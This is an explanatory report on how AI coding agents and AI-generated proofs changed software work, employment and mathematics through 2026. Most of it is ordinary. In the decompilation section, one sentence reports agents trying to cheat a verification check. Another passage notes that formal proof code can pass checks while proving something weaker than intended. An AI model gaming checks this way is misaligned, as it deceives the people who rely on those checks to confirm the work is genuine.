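In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

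| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

These gains are much larger than those found by Chen and Stratton, partly because they average over everyone at a firm, including people who hardly use the tools. The GitHub study also relies mainly on public projects, and its effects are largest for less active developers. Some people may adopt an agent just as they start a busy project, which would inflate the gains. Demirer and colleagues tried to limit this by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks.

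In both studies, the gain shrinks between code and finished software. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows it is 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. In the simplest weak-link formula, with an elasticity of 0.25, output would rise by only 26% if AI did half of the work (measured by cost) for free.

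More software doesn't necessarily mean more use of it. In four online stores, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any store. The new apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Their data leave out software that companies write for themselves.

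### A company that set out to double its output

People appear to benefit more from working with AI as they get used to it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit its engineers' spending on AI tools.

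| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an automated tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |

The company did not reach its target until the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month and attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI, about half of the doubling on a logarithmic scale. The rest is a company-wide rise, which AI may also have helped cause. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically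 significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods wrongly attribute some of AI's effect to company-wide changes over time.

Pull requests grew larger, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a target, and longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022. In older projects the increase was 12%, which could be chance. The smaller gain in older projects fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on established projects. Spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

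Each reviewer's load doubled, and most of the extra reviews approved the change without comment. The share of changes that engineers later undid did not rise, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses breakdowns and code that is hard to maintain, which may not cause trouble for years.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that Microsoft engineers who adopted agents in January 2026 merged 24% more pull requests over the next four months than they otherwise would have (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The researchers based this estimate on the output of colleagues who used neither of the two tools in the study. Compared with weeks when they didn't use an agent, the same engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used one on three days, and 50% more when they used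 one on five or more. This weekly comparison is weaker evidence, because people may use agents most when their work is easy to delegate. The three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and they say that this may have influenced their study.

These figures all measure the amount of code, not its value. They make it very unlikely that the 19% slowdown of early 2025 still applies to most engineers, but they don't support claims that AI has multiplied the industry's output. The best reading is that agents up to spring 2026 increased the code submitted per engineer at large firms by roughly 20–50%, and increased finished software by less.

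### From writing code to directing it

An engineer who works with an agent spends less time typing code and more time saying what it should do and checking the result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines this division of work in about 400,000 sessions that 235,000 people had with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. The study used another model to list the decisions in each transcript and classify who had made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI compresses the middle layer of the work while people keep the layers on either side.

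In a typical session, the person gives about four instructions. After each one, Claude takes around ten actions, such as reading files, editing code or running commands, and writes about 2,400 words. The person has to read enough of this to decide what to ask for next.

The share of sessions spent fixing broken code also fell, from 33% to 19% over the seven months. The share spent installing, running and monitoring software rose from 14% to 21%, and the share spent on data analysis and writing doubled to about 20%. Anthropic leaves out sessions with nobody there to steer the agent, which are a substantial share of its use, so people probably make a smaller share of the decisions overall than these figures suggest.

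A senior engineer quoted by Murphy-Hill and colleagues said a coding task often took five to ten prompts to clarify, then several more to report errors, with 10 to 15 minutes of waiting after each. During the waits, the engineer reviewed colleagues' code, read design documents or went to meetings. Others said they ran several streams of work at once, or took on jobs they would previously have put off, such as splitting a huge set of tests into five files. This way of working may be why engineers find it hard to say how long a task took.

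Reviewing has become a larger part of the job, but AI is taking over some of that too. Osmani reports in *Agentic Code Review* that more than one in five code reviews on GitHub now involve an agent. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviews had overtaken human ones within months of the target. Companies can therefore relieve the review bottleneck by accepting less human checking. Whether that is safe depends on how many faults the automated reviewer misses, which none of these studies measured.

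### Who can direct an agent

Anthropic also asked whether a person needs to be a programmer to get good results. A model rated each user's expertise in the task, regardless of their job. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if they could state exactly which rules an accounting program must follow and notice when it got a case wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language would count as a beginner.

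A session counted as a "verified success" if the model judged that the person had achieved their aim and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. The figures compare sessions of the same kind, estimated value and month.

| Outcome | Novices | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% for intermediate users and above |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% for intermediate users and above |
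| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% for experts |
| Gave up after trouble without writing any code | 19% | 5–7% for everyone else |

Most of the benefit comes from reaching an intermediate level. Occupation mattered much less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

Anthropic concludes that knowing the problem matters more than being able to code. The evidence is suggestive, but the expertise rating depends partly on whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user, so a person whose session is going badly may look like a novice. In that case, some of the gap between novices and experts would exist because failure lowered the rating. Anthropic also can't see whether anyone used the code afterwards, and it sells the product it studied.

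Success in a single session is also a limited test. A lawyer who gets a working script for finding missing clauses in contracts has done something that once required a programmer, but maintaining a bank's payment system for ten years requires knowledge that a single session doesn't test. The finding is a greater threat to programmers who mainly build small tools for other departments than to those who look after large systems.

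It is less clear whether AI helps senior engineers more than junior ones. Several Microsoft engineers thought that experienced people could break work down and judge the results better, and one worried that juniors "don't know what they don't know". But the measured gains at Microsoft were larger for junior engineers than for mid-level ones. In a study by He and colleagues, gains did not differ significantly between levels, except that managers, many of whom had written little code before, gained the most. Counts of merged pull requests may miss the difference those Microsoft engineers described, since a junior can merge more changes without learning to tell a good one from a bad one.

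### Employment

*AI and Coder Employment* (2026), by the Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto, gives the most careful estimate of AI's effect on programmers' jobs in the United States. Crane and Soto define coders as workers in the occupations where programming matters most, about 3.7% of all employment. The number of coders grew by almost 5% a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and by about 1% a year afterwards.

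The industries that employ coders also slowed down after the pandemic, for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI. So Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if coders had stayed the same share of each industry's workforce. If a bank with 100 coders increases its other staff by 5%, it should have 105 coders. If it has only 102, the shortfall suggests that something affected coders in particular. After this adjustment, the number of coders has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than before.

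Over three years, this adds up to about 500,000 jobs, from a base of 5.8 million. Crane and Soto warn that this is not the number of jobs AI has destroyed, since many of these people will have found other work, and some may use their coding skills in jobs that aren't classified as coding. The 3-point estimate is also less certain than it looks. About half of the results stop being statistically significant with broader or narrower definitions of a coder. A US tax change in 2022 made software development more expensive, and a formal test dates the break to June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. But the gap widened mainly from mid-2024, which would fit companies responding gradually to better tools.

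Listings for software developers on the job site Indeed fell by more than half in 2022 and 2023, were mostly flat from 2024, and had begun to edge up by early 2026. The worst of that fall came before agents existed, when interest rates were rising and companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back, so it is poor evidence that AI replaced developers. Crane and Soto also found no break in coders' wages.

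Chen and Stratton compared firms directly and found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but for engineers they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a sizeable effect on engineers is still possible.

### Entry-level hiring

The clearest job losses are among beginners. AEI, a US think tank, reports that a Stanford study of payroll data found the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak. Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* that employment had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but only for younger workers. Neither pattern proves AI is the cause, because companies that expect a bad year usually cut junior hiring first.

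*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studied 5,425 large firms that used GitHub's service for businesses. Each firm's contract review date was set before GitHub began selling its Copilot assistant to businesses in 2023, and GitHub's sales staff used the review to offer Copilot. Firms with earlier dates therefore tended to adopt it sooner, for a reason unrelated to how their business was doing. This makes it easier to tell which later changes at the firms were caused by Copilot.

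A year after the review, firms were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot, and their hiring of technical staff was about 8% lower (0.087 log points). If only the additional adopters changed their hiring, it fell by about 36% at those firms (0.087/0.193 = 0.45 log points). Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 45%. Firms did not dismiss more people, and their hiring of systems and infrastructure staff, who write less code, did not fall.

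The design is strong but the figures are imprecise. The interval for technical hiring runs from 3% to 65%, and for junior engineers from 1% to 85%. Headcount didn't change detectably within a year, which is unsurprising because a firm hires few people in a year compared with the number it already employs. The tool studied was the Copilot of 2023 and 2024, which mostly completed lines of code and answered questions. Agents do more of what junior engineers used to do, so the effect may have grown, but no study of this quality covers them yet.

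A fall in junior hiring could cause a shortage of senior engineers later, much as the cap on training places did in radiology. Employers have little reason to prevent it, since a junior they train can leave for a rival.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

Layoff announcements make AI's effect look more dramatic than the employment data do, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of these announcements are misleading. The payments company Block cut 4,000 people in February 2026 and credited AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, cited AI when it laid off about 1,000 people in April, but an activist investor had already demanded savings, and many of the jobs were in its augmented reality division rather than spread across programming. The press linked AI to the 3,000 jobs that the accounting software company Intuit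 cut in May, but Intuit's chief executive denied the connection.

Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that file notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if AI was a reason. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had done so. Its notice covered 46 workers, about 0.2% of the roughly 25,000 people in all the notices. Companies may have reasons to leave the box empty, so the true share is probably higher. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 2% had made large staff cuts because of AI they had already put to use, while 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI.

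Narayanan and Kapoor treat the anticipatory cuts as evidence that executives believe misleading stories about AI. But programmers still lose their jobs in these cuts, and Crane and Soto note that firms may stop hiring before AI has made anyone more productive. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that layoffs are the wrong place to look for AI's effect on jobs is better supported. The contract-date study found that companies that adopt AI tend to hire fewer people and let their workforce shrink as employees leave.

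### A volunteer community and the newest models

The company studies end by April 2026, and much stronger models have come out since. One of the few places to see the effect of these models is decomp.dev, a website where volunteers tracked their progress in rebuilding the code of old video games.

Games ship as machine code, which computers can run but people can hardly read. In matching decompilation, a volunteer writes readable code for one small part of a game, turns it into machine code and checks whether the result is identical to the original. A large game has thousands of these parts, and the work used to take years. In 2024, Luke Street created a site that showed the percentage finished for each game. He meant the rising number to keep people motivated.

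Decompiling games suits AI agents unusually well because the original game is a complete specification and a computer can check every attempt. Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard* gives Street's account of how quickly the models improved. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 already seemed familiar with the volunteers' tools, but people had to do a lot of tidying up, and the cost was far too high for the results. Later models, such as GPT-6 Astra, are cheaper, work for longer and write more natural code.

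In October 2026 Street announced the end of the public index and leaderboard. According to GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken*, some people had been copying unfinished projects and completing them with AI against the wishes of those who started them. Others rushed out barely working versions of the games for modern computers. The percentages, which had once reflected skilled effort, had become "a hollow numbers game". The Dutch outlet Gameliner's *Decompilatie website stopt* reports that the site stays online for existing projects but accepts no new ones.

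Street's reason for closing was the damage to the community. He still thinks human guidance and review improve the result, and Tom's Hardware reports that models without guidance can produce code that passes the check but doesn't read like the original developers' work. In another project, the developer Maurice Heumann found agents trying to cheat the check. So people still contribute judgement, but the many hours of matching that made up most of the hobby are no longer necessary.

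Other volunteers have had the opposite problem, receiving AI contributions too poor to use. Jazzband, a group that maintained open-source software and let every member change the code, announced in March 2026 that it was winding down. One of its organisers, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that only one in ten AI-generated pull requests met project standards. Its volunteers would have had to spend their time rejecting bad code. The complaint predates the newest models and may be less true of them, though careless people can still submit poor work with a good model.

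Decompilation was easy to hand over to AI because it has a perfect specification, which most paid software work lacks. The closest equivalents are jobs such as translating a working program into another language, where engineers can run the old and new versions side by side and compare the results. Agents are likely to take over most of the labour in those jobs first. Where nobody has written down what the software should do, engineers still spend a large part of their week working that out, and studies so far show no sign that AI has much reduced that time.

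## What is left for mathematicians and scientists to do?

Mathematics suits AI agents even better than decompiling games does, because a conjecture is a precise statement and a computer can check every step of a proposed proof. OpenAI's models began solving open problems in 2026 as their pretraining loss fell, and by early December AI had solved some of the most famous ones.

### What AI proved in the autumn of 2026

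On 6 October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, in very slightly fewer than n log n steps for a signal of n points. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses them in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). According to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (December 2026), OpenAI proved on 24 November that the minimum is about n√(log n) steps in the standard model of such calculations.

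The same day, OpenAI released a proof that multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) explains that decades of work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37. For n = 10,000, the school method takes a trillion steps, the best earlier method 3 billion and the new one 1 billion. These figures leave out constant factors, which can be so large that a method is useless in practice. According to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, results like this one don't matter at all for ordinary life for now.

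On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four known forces. Here, "exists" means that its equations define a consistent theory without approximations. A committee of five outside physicists said on 10 November that it was satisfied with the proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

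On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, concerns the points where a function linked to the prime numbers equals zero.

Six papers by an unreleased OpenAI model, dated 4 December, disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the model built a space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

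These are the best known of a much larger number of results. Understanding AI counts 706 significant ones that OpenAI released at once in October, an event mathematicians call "The Drop".

### Who did what

People posed all of these problems and built most of the theory around them. Their role during the proofs is harder to determine because OpenAI's models worked inside the company. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* reports Alpöge's account of his own part. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then overtook him and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations.

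In August a colleague had simply asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed but improved a bound on how many of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, as Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes. Alpöge's steering may explain the difference between August and November, but the model may also have improved in between, so the comparison can't show how much the steering mattered. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

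| Result | Earlier human work | What people have done since |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform | The n log n method | David Harvey wrote a note on the related method for multiplying whole numbers |
| Matrix multiplication | Decades of faster and faster methods | Outside researchers re-proved the faster method |
| Yang–Mills theory | Tadeusz Balaban's techniques from the 1980s | Five physicists checked what the proof establishes |
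| Riemann hypothesis | Large parts of number theory | Two groups checked the code |
| Smooth Poincaré conjecture | Michael Freedman's 1982 theorem on continuous matching | Specialists have begun to examine the papers |

Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the Yang–Mills problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. He believes ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. On that account, the AI mostly supplied labour for a plan that a person had already made. Similarly, Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis uses many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. An OpenAI model proved that hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, on 6 October. Keating's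 first impression of the full Riemann proof was that it is completely different, so this account may not fit it.

People have also improved on what the models found. In May an OpenAI model solved a 1946 problem of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be one unit apart. Erdős had guessed that the number hardly grows faster than n. According to *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026), the model built arrangements with n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε was about 10^−38, and the mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014. In September OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a stronger result in November, though Alpöge's work relies heavily on AI too.

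The Yang–Mills committee complained in Douglas, Gross and colleagues' *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026) that OpenAI's proof did not properly credit the human work it rests on. In May, the mathematician Melanie Wood and others had recognised ideas similar to those in the Erdős proof in earlier literature that it did not cite. She told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that a person who knew of those results and left them out would be guilty of malpractice.

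If mathematicians keep unfinished work private for fear that AI will use it without credit, both people and models will have fewer new ideas to build on. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis for almost 12 years, and his 900-page draft appeared hours after Alpöge's announcement. He had avoided AI partly because he feared a model might produce a proof from his ideas without crediting him, says Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised his doctorate.

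### What a computer check settles

Mathematicians can trust such proofs mainly because of Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs as code. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), which translates the proof of the original three-dimensional conjecture into Lean, explains that if a proof passes this check, its statement holds and nobody needs to read the proof itself.

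A writer can put the word "sorry" in place of a step they haven't yet proved. Anyone checking a finished proof therefore has to confirm that no "sorry" remains and that the code uses no extra axioms. Two independent groups did this within a day for the 17-million-line Riemann proof, using several different checking programs. A mistake could have gone undetected only if every one of those programs had a bug that let it through.

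Translating proofs into code that a computer can check used to be slow, specialised human work. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, began a multi-year project in 2024 to put Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Claude finished it in eleven days, with some 14 million lines of code, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). GPT-6 Astra translated and checked the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

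The proof checker Lean doesn't check whether the statement being proved is the one people care about. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7, because there are no such numbers. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) notes in an appendix that code can pass every check while assuming a condition that nothing satisfies or proving something weaker than its author intended.

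How hard it is to rule out a mismatch between the formal statement and the original problem depends on the field. The Riemann hypothesis was fairly easy because Lean users had written down its statement long before anyone could prove it. For Yang–Mills, Lean had no ready-made definition of a quantum field theory, so someone had to define the theory before anyone could prove that it exists. The committee's main job was to read the formal statement, backed by about a million lines of code, and confirm that it matched the problem.

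Physicists still disagree about whether OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof solves the prize problem. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, points out in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem description excludes "weak existence" unless the proof also establishes properties of the theory. A proof of weak existence shows only that some approximations in a sequence approach a limit, and a different selection might approach a different limit. For example, taking every second term of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 gives a limit of 0 or 1, depending on where we start. OpenAI acknowledges in its accompanying paper that the proof does not show that the infinite-volume limit is unique, according to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*.

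Woit concludes that the claim to have solved the existence half of the prize problem is wrong. But Witten, who wrote the official description with Arthur Jaffe, calls the proof a very important milestone, and Jaffe sat on the committee that accepted it. Nobody in this dispute has found an error in the checked theorem. The two sides disagree about what the prize asked for, and people have to settle that. The other half of the problem, the "mass gap", was still open in late November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026).

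A computer-checked proof can also differ from its published explanation. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not follow the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. In the Poincaré release, too, the main paper and the Lean proof use different methods to tell the new space from the ordinary sphere. Mathematicians who study the paper may therefore learn little about the proof the computer checked.

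### Who explains the proofs

For most of history, a mathematician could only be sure a proof was correct by understanding its reasoning. The proof checker Lean can confirm a proof without anyone understanding it. Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. His attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, or about 17 years of reading at 40 pages a day.

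Mathematicians may come to understand AI proofs quickly. Defector reports that others soon cut the Riemann code from 17 million lines to 300,000, and then to 76,000, and that leading mathematicians are starting to understand the argument. Human experts had unpacked the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks of its release, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

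AI is moving into explanation, which looks like a natural role for people. The Yang–Mills committee planned to study OpenAI's 1,147-page manuscript privately and explain it. Woit notes that within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations. In late November, after much criticism, the committee published the manuscript, which its members do not claim to understand fully. AI may soon write better explanations than people do, but somebody still has to read them if the aim is for people to understand mathematics.

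Mathematicians disagree about whether that is the aim. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share, follow and gain insight from. By that definition, the Riemann code is not yet a proof. They concede that people's proofs often have gaps and small mistakes that Lean would reject. Their definition suits people who read a proof better than people who use the theorem. Many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and all of them became secure on 20 November, whether or not anybody understood why the hypothesis is true.

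### What mathematicians expect

Several of the researchers closest to these problems expect AI to overtake them. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* reports that in August Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, long a prominent sceptic, conceded a major bet about AI's mathematical ability. Litt wrote that the models couldn't yet do certain kinds of high-quality research but would before long. The same month, an OpenAI model solved a problem that the theorist Henry Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) calls that earlier work some of his proudest and describes his reaction as a complicated mix of feelings.

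Aaronson wrote in November that researchers used to spend years collecting clues about old questions, but that those questions were now simply getting answered. His example is a quantum computing theorem that Yupan Liu proved with AI's help. According to Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH*T* (2026), the theorem would have been one of the top results of 2025 in its field, and Aaronson had to remind himself that it had been proved.

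The journalist Alberto Romero collects reactions to the Riemann proof in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (The Algorithmic Bridge). Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prizes, called the announcement historic. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer this. Conrad called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

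In *Terence Tao*, a March interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, one of the most respected living mathematicians predicted that teams of people and AI would dominate mathematics for a lot longer. Tao may be underestimating AI. According to Understanding AI, he had also suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and it came sooner. The autumn's results don't yet contradict his prediction about teams, because a person steered the Riemann proof, though Claude did much of the hardest work.

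Defector warns that mathematics could run short of good questions. While mathematicians struggle with one conjecture, they develop a sense of which methods are promising and come up with new conjectures. If AI answers the old questions in a few months, people lose the practice that produced the new ones. AI might learn to pose good conjectures itself, though that skill, like choosing research projects, is hard to train. The loss of practice also affects students, who learn research by solving problems that experts consider manageable, many of which AI can now solve.

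Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student, has called on mathematicians to avoid working with AI companies and to protect the present way of doing research. According to Noahpinion, this is very unlikely to happen and would fail if people tried it. Others are trying to adapt. Planet Musings' *Proofs and Prompts* (2026) describes an October meeting at Harvard where 32 mathematicians discussed how the field should evaluate and publish research, use Lean and deal with AI companies.

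Jobs may change more slowly than research. Most academic mathematicians also teach, and universities do not base the number of posts on how many problems are solved. In the long run, research posts depend on whether governments and universities will pay for people to understand results that machines produce. Mathematicians are unlikely to earn a living from spectators, as chess players do.

In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, Aaronson considers a future in which nobody pays people to do research. He acknowledges that something would be lost if AI did all of it, but says most people already find meaning in family, community and art. He would accept such a future given the realistic alternatives. That may console people who already have careers, but it is little help to a student choosing one.

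### Where experiments set the pace

Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, points out that the Yang–Mills problem had a fixed target, an existing strategy and a proof that a computer could check. Quantum gravity, the attempt to reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity, has no agreed statement to prove. Jejjala's colleague Kevin Goldstein expects the world's best mathematicians and theoretical physicists to be machines within five years, but still thinks a theory of quantum gravity is unlikely soon, mainly because experiments can't easily reach the energies at which it would matter.

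Even with good data, the right idea may not be clear at first. Patel's example is Copernicus, whose model of circular orbits around the Sun predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older model with the Earth at the centre. Anyone who graded theories by accuracy, as one would in reinforcement learning, might have rejected the better idea.

Medicine has clear tests, but they are slow. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 is the last large test before a company seeks approval. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. According to its announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. By contrast, it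 took a computer only hours to translate and check the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI released on 8 September.

A trial like this is hard to shorten because a shorter trial needs many more patients. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16 × (σ/δ)² patients, where δ is the difference the drug makes and σ is how much patients vary. Suppose patients lose 200 millilitres of lung capacity a year on average, the drug halves the loss, and σ is 300 millilitres. After a year δ is 100 millilitres, and each group needs 144 patients. After three months δ is only 25 millilitres, and each group needs 2,304 patients, 16 times as many. The shorter trial would also miss side effects that appear later.

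Clinical trials are a bottleneck, and designing drugs faster doesn't shorten them. AI could help more by choosing better candidates. If one drug in ten now survives its trials and AI raised that to one in five, half as many drugs would have to enter trials for each one approved. One Phase 3 trial can't show whether AI chooses that well, and several dozen would take years to finish.

In drug trials, doctors have to recruit and treat patients, watch for harm and decide when to stop, and regulators have to judge the results. If AI produces many more promising drugs, trials will need more of these people. Scientists who mainly analyse data or design molecules are in a weaker position, because AI can do more of that work without waiting for a patient or an instrument.
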